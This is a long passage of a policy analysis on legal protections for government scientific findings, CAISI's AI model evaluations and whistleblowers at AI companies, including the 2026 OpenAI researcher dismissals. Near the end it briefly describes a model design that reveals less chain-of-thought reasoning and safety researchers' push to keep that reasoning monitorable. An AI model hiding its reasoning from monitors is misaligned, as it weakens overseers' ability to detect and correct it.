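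Five days later NOAA put out an unsigned statement that rebuked the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". The inspector general traced the statement to Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, who had asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for a correction or an explanation. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, said that he then got a call at three in the morning and understood that disobeying would be "a fireable offense" (Thomas, 2020, *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal*).

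Four people complained, including Tonko and NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean. Because the accused were senior, the integrity officer asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body, to investigate. Its panel rejected a complaint about limits on talking to the media. But it found that Jacobs and NOAA's communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken the policy by failing to consult the forecasters and issuing a statement under political pressure.

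NOAA official Stephen Volz accepted all the findings on 15 June 2020, nine months after the complaints. His *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* (2020) made ten recommendations on matters such as training and drafting statements with the Commerce Department, but none on discipline. McLean objected that the head of a scientific agency has to know when to say no and be prepared to walk away.

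The policy covered only NOAA's staff, so the panel couldn't question the Commerce officials who had pressured Jacobs and Roberts to issue the statement. According to *FY 2020 Scientific and Research Misconduct Annual Report* (McLean, 2021), the panel thought several of those officials could probably have been in violation too. The process did apply to Jacobs and Roberts, who had argued against issuing any statement and had twice asked to remove the reference to Birmingham.

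The inspector general could investigate the whole Commerce Department, and she blamed it for a flawed process that had largely shut NOAA out. But Government Executive's *IG* (2020) reports that she accused the department of thwarting publication of her full findings, and that the department denied it. The House Science Committee also asked to interview Commerce staff, but the department had not yet agreed to the requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Expresses Concern Over Assessment Into Alleged Violation*.

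Jacobs reasonably argued that the policy applied to research, not press statements, and that nobody had suppressed or altered a forecast. The policy didn't explicitly mention agency statements, but Volz concluded that it covered everything from journal articles to tweets.

The finding did Jacobs's career little lasting harm. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of NOAA in a 51–47 vote on a group of 107 nominees (Frazin, 2025, *‘Sharpiegate’ Meteorologist Confirmed As NOAA Chief*). In July 2025 NOAA had put Volz and its deputy general counsel, Jeff Dillen, on leave on the same day (Johansen and Cusick, 2025, *NOAA places 2 veteran officials on leave*). Volz's letter cited an investigation into his "recent conduct", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. CNN noted that the hurricane case appeared to be the two men's only major connection, but that the moves could be a coincidence.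 NOAA said they were unrelated.

### How well agencies follow their policies

GAO's 2019 review covered nine agencies, including NIST. Seven had taken steps to tell staff about their scientific-integrity policies, and four had checked whether the policies were working. NIST had done neither, though it did have a complaint procedure. Evaluators at CAISI, which is part of NIST, can't use a policy that nobody has explained to them. The Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, agreed with GAO's recommendations. The review did not examine whether officials were interfering with research.

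The main evidence on that question comes from surveys of federal scientists, most of them run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In 2007 it sent a questionnaire to nearly 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency, and 1,586 (about 29 per cent) replied. Of these, 889 said they had experienced political interference at least once in the previous five years. Even if none of the scientists who didn't reply had experienced any, that would be 16 per cent of everyone contacted.

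The group's 2018 survey went to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies, and about 4,200 (roughly 7 per cent) replied. GAO notes that many of them reported censorship, especially of work on climate change. The survey shows that scientists in many agencies had complaints, but with so few replies it can't show how common censorship was. Scientists with a grievance had more reason to answer, though some may have kept quiet out of fear.

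Formal complaints are much rarer. In fiscal year 2020, NOAA's integrity officer held six consultations with people who had concerns, and none led to a formal allegation.

### The Scientific Integrity Act

Tonko's House bill, *H.R. 1106* (2025), would rewrite section 1009 and set minimum requirements for every agency's policy. A nearly identical Senate bill, the *Scientific Integrity Act* (2026), or S. 4545, followed on 14 May 2026.

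The bill would require agencies to ban suppressing or altering findings, or delaying their release "without scientific merit". Scientists could present their work at conferences and submit it to journals. An agency could require them to submit findings for review first, but the only purpose the bill gives for this review is to check technical accuracy.

The right to speak doesn't cover talking to journalists. An earlier version of the bill would have let scientists discuss their research with the media without approval, but the House Science Committee removed that provision in 2019. *Efforts Mounting to Reinforce Scientific Integrity at Federal Agencies* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the committee then approved the bill 25 to 6, with six Republicans in favor.

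The bill would require each agency to have an integrity officer who is a career employee with research experience, and a process for hearings and appeals. If anyone overruled the officer outside that process, the agency head would have to tell Congress and the White House science office within 30 days. This reporting requirement is probably the bill's most useful provision, because Congress might not otherwise learn about such interference.

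The bill sets no penalties and gives scientists no right to sue. Rep. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican who voted against it in 2019, called it a "paper tiger" for lacking penalties. Berman, who supports the bill, also wants possible sanctions and stronger powers to investigate senior officials.

Section 1009 applies only to civilian agencies. The bill covers any agency that does research, so it should apply to the NSA, which now has a leading role in testing frontier models. But the bill has no provisions on classified work. Its right to publish is "subject to existing law", so classified findings would stay secret, and it does not explicitly give integrity officers the power to check whether an official classified a result to avoid embarrassment.

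The White House science office would also have to approve each agency's policy. Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, has reportedly helped manage CAISI, so he would be approving rules meant to protect its findings from officials in his position. An agency could keep its existing policy if its head declared it adequate and the science office agreed.

As of May 2026, the House bill had 132 cosponsors, only one of them a Republican, and had not advanced since its introduction (Reed 2026, *The Scientific Integrity Act Just Got Its Biggest Boost in Seven Years*). Both bills lapse in early January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide whether a new version gets a hearing.

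### Would these rules have kept CAISI publishing?

Trump's 2025 order provides a good argument against the June 2026 instruction that CAISI stop publishing its assessments. The order directs agency heads to publish, in a timely manner, the data and conclusions behind scientific information that the agency expects to have "a clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private decisions. A hospital choosing an AI model, or an official deciding whether to restrict one, could well rely on a CAISI assessment.

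But officials can avoid the order's requirements in several ways. The agency decides whether information is influential enough to be covered. Publication must be consistent with policies that protect national security and confidential business information, and the agency head alone decides whether the order applies to a national-security function. A CAISI employee could complain only through a process run by a political appointee, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

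The Scientific Integrity Act would have made the halt harder to justify.

| Provision | Would it have applied to the halt? |
|---|---|
| Ban on suppression and unscientific delay | Probably; officials reportedly wanted time to implement an executive order, which is not a scientific reason |
| Ban on institutional barriers to timely communication | Probably, because the instruction covered CAISI's assessments in general |
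| Right to publish | Partly; staff could have submitted work on openly available models to a journal, but confidentiality law would limit what they wrote about companies' unreleased ones |
| Career integrity officer | Yes; the officer could have ruled against the halt but not lifted it |
| Hearing and appeal | Yes, if someone had complained |
| Report to Congress | Only if the officer had ruled and someone had then overruled the decision |

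The ban on delay might even be too strict. If CAISI had held back a report for two weeks while a developer fixed a dangerous flaw, it would have done so for security reasons, not scientific ones. The bill should allow such short delays, with a deadline.

It would still have been hard to hold the right person responsible. Sean Cairncross, who was reportedly among those who gave the instruction, works in the White House. The bill's definition of covered people might be broad enough to include him, but the bill requires each agency head to enforce the policy only within the agency. A Commerce official who passed on his instruction would be much easier to hold responsible, as Jacobs was in the Dorian case. Officials at Commerce headquarters, who escaped responsibility in that case, would be less likely to do so under the bill, because the department oversees research and so would probably need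 its own policy.

A ruling would also have come late. On NOAA's timetable, a complaint filed in mid-June 2026 would get a decision in about April 2027. By then developers would have replaced most of the models that CAISI had tested.

### Elections, expertise and who judges

Rep. Frank Lucas, the Republican who proposed removing the media provision, argued that every administration deserves to shape policy and message, saying, "That's why we hold elections." Posey objected to giving so much authority to "unelected" officials. They are right that voters should be able to change what an agency does. Under the bill, a Commerce Secretary could still read a CAISI report on a dangerous model and decide to do nothing, but could not stop others from reading it.

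He could also tell CAISI to stop testing American models, since choosing what to study is normally a management decision. A rule that protects findings but not research programs may lead officials to cancel tests that might embarrass them. GAO reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists has a similar worry, that officials can favor research that suits their agenda without breaking any policy.

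Scientists can also invoke "integrity" to protect their opinions on policy. Suppose CAISI reported that a model completed 28 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and recommended on that basis that the developer not release it. The number is a finding, but the recommendation depends on how much risk is acceptable, which elected officials should decide. The bill protects "scientific or technical findings" without defining the term, so an evaluator could file a complaint if an appointee deleted the recommendation. CAISI could avoid most of these disputes by putting its recommendations in a separate document.

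Political appointees can also use the complaint process. The *2021 Scientific and Research Misconduct Annual Report* (Kapnick, 2023) lists a case in which a NOAA appointee accused a senior career official of misconduct. The official had sent emails urging staff to use only the best possible science in the National Climate Assessment, a major government report.

*The Scientific Integrity Act*, from the Office of Rep. Paul Tonko, acknowledges that both parties have interfered with science. In 2013 a federal judge overruled President Obama's health secretary, calling her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies*.

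The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the 2025 order as a way to stop officials from misusing science for political ends. Some of the order's examples are fair. Federal fisheries officials based an opinion on a worst-case projection for right whales that they thought was very likely wrong, and an appeals court overturned the opinion. Defenders can point out that Biden's rules had political aims too. Carlton Fields' *Restoring Gold Standard Science Executive Order* explains that his memorandum emphasized equity in how the government delivers its programs.

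Critics say the administration is doing what its order condemns. Reed writes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has counted 562 "attacks on science" since January 2025 and considers about a third of them potential violations of scientific integrity. The total is weak evidence because the group chose what to count, but the examples include officials delaying reports and ordering scientists to withdraw peer-reviewed papers.

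The two sides disagree more about who should judge violations than about what good science is. The order calls for reproducible methods, clear statements of uncertainty and unbiased peer review, which would improve most AI evaluations. But it assigns complaints to a political appointee, who may report to the person accused. After the Dorian case, Volz recommended an arrangement with Commerce's inspector general for investigating senior political officials. That seems better, because an inspector general can follow a complaint beyond a single agency. However, the president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in early 2025.

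## Statutes that order an agency to produce and publish findings

Congress can pass a law that requires an agency to produce a specific report and sets its due date and recipients. Scientific-integrity policies don't require anyone to write a report. An agency that doesn't deliver a report required by law has broken that law, and nobody has to prove that an official meant to hide anything. Laws like this govern the Pentagon's weapons testers, the national climate assessment and the monthly jobs figures, and the second Trump administration has put all three under strain.

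### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees trials of new weapons under realistic combat conditions.

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation access to any Defense Department records the job requires, and the right to take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. By 31 January each year, the Director must send a report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. The Army, Navy and Air Force may comment on a draft, but if they miss the Director's deadline, the Director can send the report without their comments. If the report is classified, Congress must also get an unclassified version.

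The Director's reports on individual weapons have more direct consequences. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the Director first approves the test plan in writing, and the manufacturer's employees generally can't take part in the test. The Director then reports an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can't decide to move a major weapon from limited to full production until Congress's defense committees receive the report in "precisely the same form" in which the Secretary received it.

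The Secretary can still order a weapon that fails its tests, such as a missile that misses half its targets, but Congress will have the Director's finding before full production begins. "Limited" production can also be very large. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full production after years of delayed testing. A similar rule for AI models would need to limit how many customers a developer could serve in a "preview" before the evaluator reported.

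In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), his reason was that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, while the posts listed in an appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. The appendix also shows that the number of posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026.

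The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programs had finished testing and others had been cancelled or merged. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing weapons outside their expertise. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that ran it. An AI evaluator that left its transcripts with a contractor or the developer could lose access to them in the same way.

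The law already required the office to have "sufficient professional staff" and its own line in the president's budget. Neither requirement prevented a budget cut of nearly 80 per cent, though the separate line made the cut easy to see. Congress responded with a clause in the 2026 defense act that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argues that GAO's audit shows he isn't meeting that requirement.

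Hegseth's order spared, at least on paper, the functions that the statute names, so Congress has to name a task in the statute if it wants that task to survive. The statute doesn't explicitly mention oversight of the Pentagon's faster route for buying weapons, and as of February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that route.

The public lost access to the annual reports on 30 July 2026, when the office moved 25 years of unclassified reports to a site that requires a Defense Department access card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department feared that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses. The reports were still closed at the end of August, when Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*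 (2026) described the dispute.

The department's argument is somewhat persuasive for future reports, but foreign governments have presumably kept copies of the old ones. The legal duty to post the reports is not quite as "extraordinarily plain" as Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it. The duty in the U.S. Code's *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law* applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 122a* reproduces an exception for information that the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. No comparable exception lets him withhold the annual report from Congress.

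### The climate assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to send the president and Congress an assessment of climate change and its effects at least every four years. The first came out in 2000. The Bush administration let the November 2004 deadline for the second pass and planned to publish 21 reports on narrower subjects instead.

Three environmental groups sued in November 2006. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong held that Congress had left officials no discretion over when to deliver the assessment, and gave them until 31 May 2008. They published it two days before the court's deadline, but three and a half years after the statutory one.

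In 2018, the first Trump administration published the main volume of the fourth assessment, as the law required, without a lawsuit. The volume forecast heavy economic damage from climate change, and President Trump told reporters that he didn't believe it. Officials had discretion over the date and chose a quiet day, the Friday after Thanksgiving.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the sixth assessment, telling them it was reevaluating the report's scope. That summer the website that hosted the earlier assessments went offline. The dismissals alone probably didn't violate the act, because the fifth assessment appeared in November 2023 and the next isn't due until November 2027. A judge would probably reject a suit filed before then as premature. By the time a suit could succeed, the authors would have lost two and a half years of working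 time. Interim deadlines, such as a date for publishing the outline and the list of authors, would let someone sue much earlier.

The act also doesn't specify who writes the assessment. The assessment must cover topics including scientific uncertainties, effects on areas such as farming and energy, and trends for the next 25 to 100 years. An administration could try to satisfy the act with a short report by writers chosen for their views. In July 2025, the Energy Department published a similar climate report by five researchers known for doubting mainstream projections.

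### The jobs figures

The law requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish employment figures at least monthly. A 1985 White House directive requires the bureau to announce its release dates in advance and bars officials from commenting on the figures before they are published. A 2024 regulation requires government departments to let their statistical agencies decide what to publish and when, but CAISI isn't one of the agencies it covers.

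On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the numbers rigged, without offering evidence, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Her post carried a four-year term, but the statute adds "unless sooner removed", so she had no legal protection against dismissal. Dismissing her was also poorly suited to changing the figures, because career staff compile them and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly ready for release.

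The next report came out on schedule on 5 September with worse figures, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June's figure to a loss. So the rules protected the release of the figures but not the person in charge. They also can't rule out subtler damage that outsiders would struggle to detect, such as staff becoming reluctant to announce a large revision.

An agency can miss a scheduled publication when its funding lapses. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't survey households during the government shutdown.

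AI evaluations would be harder to protect this way. The bureau asks much the same questions every month, but a new model may need a new test, and an official who wants to delay a report can claim that the test isn't ready. A law could instead require CAISI to publish, within 30 days of a model's release, the results of whatever it had tested and a list of what it hadn't. An unfinished test would then not be a reason to withhold the whole report.

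### Demands for correction

An agency that must publish by a deadline will sometimes publish mistakes. The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as two paragraphs of a spending law, lets affected people ask an agency to correct published information and appeal within the agency if it refuses.

It has led to improvements. In 2004 a government biologist, Andrew Eller, and the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility complained that the Fish and Wildlife Service was using flawed studies of the Florida panther's habitat, which made it easier to approve building there. The service conceded in 2005 that the science was flawed and agreed to correct its documents.

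Industry has used the act to hold findings back. In 2002 an industry-backed group and farm organizations challenged the EPA's statements that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones, arguing that the agency had no officially validated test for such effects. The EPA then decided that it couldn't regulate atrazine for hormone disruption until it had such a test. Scientists did disagree about the evidence, but the same objection could be raised against almost any finding about AI deception, because nobody has an officially validated test for that either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, also sued over the first climate assessment in 2003. It dropped the case after the White House science office attached a notice that nobody had checked the assessment against the act's standards.

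The act is also one-sided, because a developer could use it to challenge a CAISI report that called its model dangerous, but a hospital couldn't use it to make CAISI release such a report. Developers would at least have trouble enforcing the act in court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, and dismissed the salt industry's complaint about government advice on salt and blood pressure. The weapons office handles objections better. It publishes the services' comments as an appendix to its report, so readers see the finding and the complaint together.

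### Who can sue

War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department* argues that Congress can't legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. The 2007 climate case shows that private groups can sometimes legally enforce such requirements.

Plaintiffs who want to force an agency to publish findings sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to discrete actions that the law requires. A duty to "conduct evaluations" of AI systems is probably too general for a judge to enforce, while a duty to publish a report on each tested model by a certain date should qualify. If the law sets no date, the judge has to decide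 whether the delay is unreasonable, and courts have tolerated delays of several years. The judge can't dictate the report's conclusions.

The plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency caused and the court can remedy. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters are injured in this way when they can't get information that a statute entitles them to. The Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which suggests that plaintiffs must also show that lacking the information harmed them. A hospital that had to choose an AI model without the required test results would have a stronger claim to standing than a citizen who was just curious about them.

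If a statute names only Congress as the recipient of a report, an outsider will have difficulty claiming a right to it. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to review the adequacy of a report to Congress because the report had no legal consequences of its own. Armstrong's case was easier because officials had produced no assessment. The safest wording would name both Congress and the public as recipients.

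The statute should also put the reporting duty on an agency official rather than the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president isn't an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a plaintiff can't use the Act to sue a president who fails to deliver a report.

### Which protections an AI evaluator would get

The most detailed proposal for CAISI is section 102 of the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan.

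| Feature | How it held up elsewhere | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery to Congress | The weapons office's duty survived the 2025 cuts, but the public lost access to its reports | A yearly report to two committees, without a duty to include each test result |
| Fixed date | The jobs figures came out on time after the dismissal; a court enforced the climate deadline, but years late | 90 days after the president submits a budget |
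| Protected tenure | The labor commissioner's term didn't protect her | None |
| Separate budget | A separate line made the weapons office's cut visible but didn't prevent it | $100 million a year authorized, plus a fund for fees |

The fee fund is the draft's best protection because CAISI could charge large developers and their licensed verifiers up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. The $100 million is only an authorization, so Congress could later provide much less. Developers would be paying their own evaluator, as with an IVO, but they couldn't switch to a more lenient one.

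CAISI's reporting deadline would slip whenever the president submits the budget late, which happens often. The section also does not stop the White House from reviewing the report before the committees receive it. The FRONTIER Act's anonymized report to Congress would cover incidents, not CAISI's own evaluations.

Protection against dismissal is rare. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short, and GAO could document the damage to the weapons office, whose own staff worked under Hegseth. Congress might not be able to give CAISI's director the same protection, because in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the single head of a powerful regulator. A director who only tested models and published results would have a better argument for protection than one who also licensed verifiers, a role the draft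 proposes.

Congress could at least copy the rule that the president must give both houses the reasons for dismissing the weapons Director. Under such a rule, the White House would have had to explain in writing why it removed Collin Burns after four days.

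## Whistleblower protection for people who work at AI companies

When a company withholds a safety finding, its own staff are best placed to reveal it. Suppose an engineer learns that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and her managers decide to release the model anyway. If she tells a state official and loses her job, most whistleblower laws will protect her only if the release was illegal.

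No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that federal protections for private-sector workers cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, has this limit. New York's law also protects an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is legal.

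SB 53 narrowed the gap in California. It prohibits developers from making misleading safety statements or violating their own safety frameworks. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, any employee can now report these violations under the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

### The parts of a claim

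To win a retaliation suit, a worker must prove that she belongs to a group the law covers, that she reported protected information to a recipient the law lists, and that her employer punished her for it. Even if she proves this, the remedy may be too small to matter.

The table compares California's SB 53, as enacted, with two federal proposals: the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which is still a bill, and section 113 of Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act. The last column shows the EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

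| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 of the draft | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same as the bill | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer reprisals |
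| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of federal law; possibly dangers too, through a cross-reference | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues with power to act | Same as the bill | An internal channel or the authorities; the public in limited cases |
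| Retaliation | Any retaliation; also contracts and policies that prevent a report | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination | Same as the bill | Any direct or indirect reprisal, including threats |
| Proof | The worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | Same test, borrowed from aviation law | Same as the bill | The worker shows a report and a harm; the employer must prove another reason |
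| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Same as the bill | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is hard to apply. LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor or board member, but legislators narrowed the definition in the last weeks before passage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

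The same article goes too far when it lists warnings made before any harm occurs as unprotected. SB 53 requires harm for most of the incidents that companies must report, but it protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that a catastrophic risk creates a danger now, even if she turns out to be wrong. The main obstacle is that the danger must be large enough to meet the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. As LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw rarely knows how many people it could kill.

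The Senate bill has no such threshold, but it protects reports that someone failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. If an engineer finds a flaw on Monday and tells a regulator on Tuesday, the company can argue that it hadn't yet had time to respond. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports of the danger.

Section 113 is weaker. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI safety. It also protects disclosures described in the whistleblower statute for federal employees, which include reports of substantial and specific dangers. A company would argue that a statute about civil servants adds no protection for its own staff, and a court could rule either way. The draft's preemption clause might also override SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Californians might then lose a clear right to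 report dangers that break no law and have only an uncertain one in its place.

The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's rules on transparency and verification. It is uncertain whether the act would protect whistleblowers at all, because only a summary of Trahan's revision was available by late November.

The EU directive covers only reports of breaches of law, but that limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring a grave danger can therefore be a breach. Kodama and Chen explain that the directive protects only workers whose contracts fall under EU law. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks from their models. That promise isn't limited to European contracts, but a worker in San Francisco probably couldn't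 sue to enforce it.

SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports. An employee who told that office about a danger that broke no law would have a weaker claim than one who told the Attorney General. It's also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

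The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the worker is a bigger threat to the employer. SB 53 lets a judge order temporary relief while the case continues, and requires the judge to consider whether the employer's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

The federal bill's double back pay is more generous, but the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity, which can be worth more than salary at an AI company. Workers could also miss the bill's first deadline. They must complain to the Labor Department before they can sue, and the procedure the bill borrows from aviation law gives them only 90 days to do so. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but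 that period applies to lawsuits.

### The equity dispute of 2024

When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to either sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or give up nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret. After Vox reported on the terms in May, OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his equity.

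In June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.

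The public allegations contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the news coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The article suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why they said so little. When someone under such an agreement stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether they have nothing to reveal or aren't free to speak.

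SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A developer can't use a contract to stop her from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, but it can still ask her to promise never to criticize the company in public. The law doesn't mention former employees or the loss of equity. The federal bill is better on this point because it covers former employees, bans discrimination after the job ends and makes any waiver of the rights it grants unenforceable.

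Securities law has had a broader rule since 2011. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024, a J.P. Morgan company paid $18 million for making clients sign agreements that broke this rule. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about their company's agreements. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so it covers a safety finding only if the finding points to one, for example because the company misled investors about it.

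The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects workers from liability under trade-secret law when they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect them from being fired and, again, doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

California also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who made the report every month and tell its officers and directors about reports at least quarterly, except those accused in a report. This should make it hard for a middle manager to suppress a finding. Anonymity will often be fragile, though, because perhaps only three people may have seen a particular test result. LawAI also warns that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable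 cause" to claim protection if she is identified.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. The newspaper's reporters soon identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

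Korbak and Balesni had argued for months that people must be able to read an AI model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. A longer *Journal* account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that Balesni and colleagues wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version that left out company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal, because METR had brought Greenblatt in to help read the Hugging Face logs.

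On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. They examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

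OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

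The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

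Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, so its reason for dismissing her is unclear.

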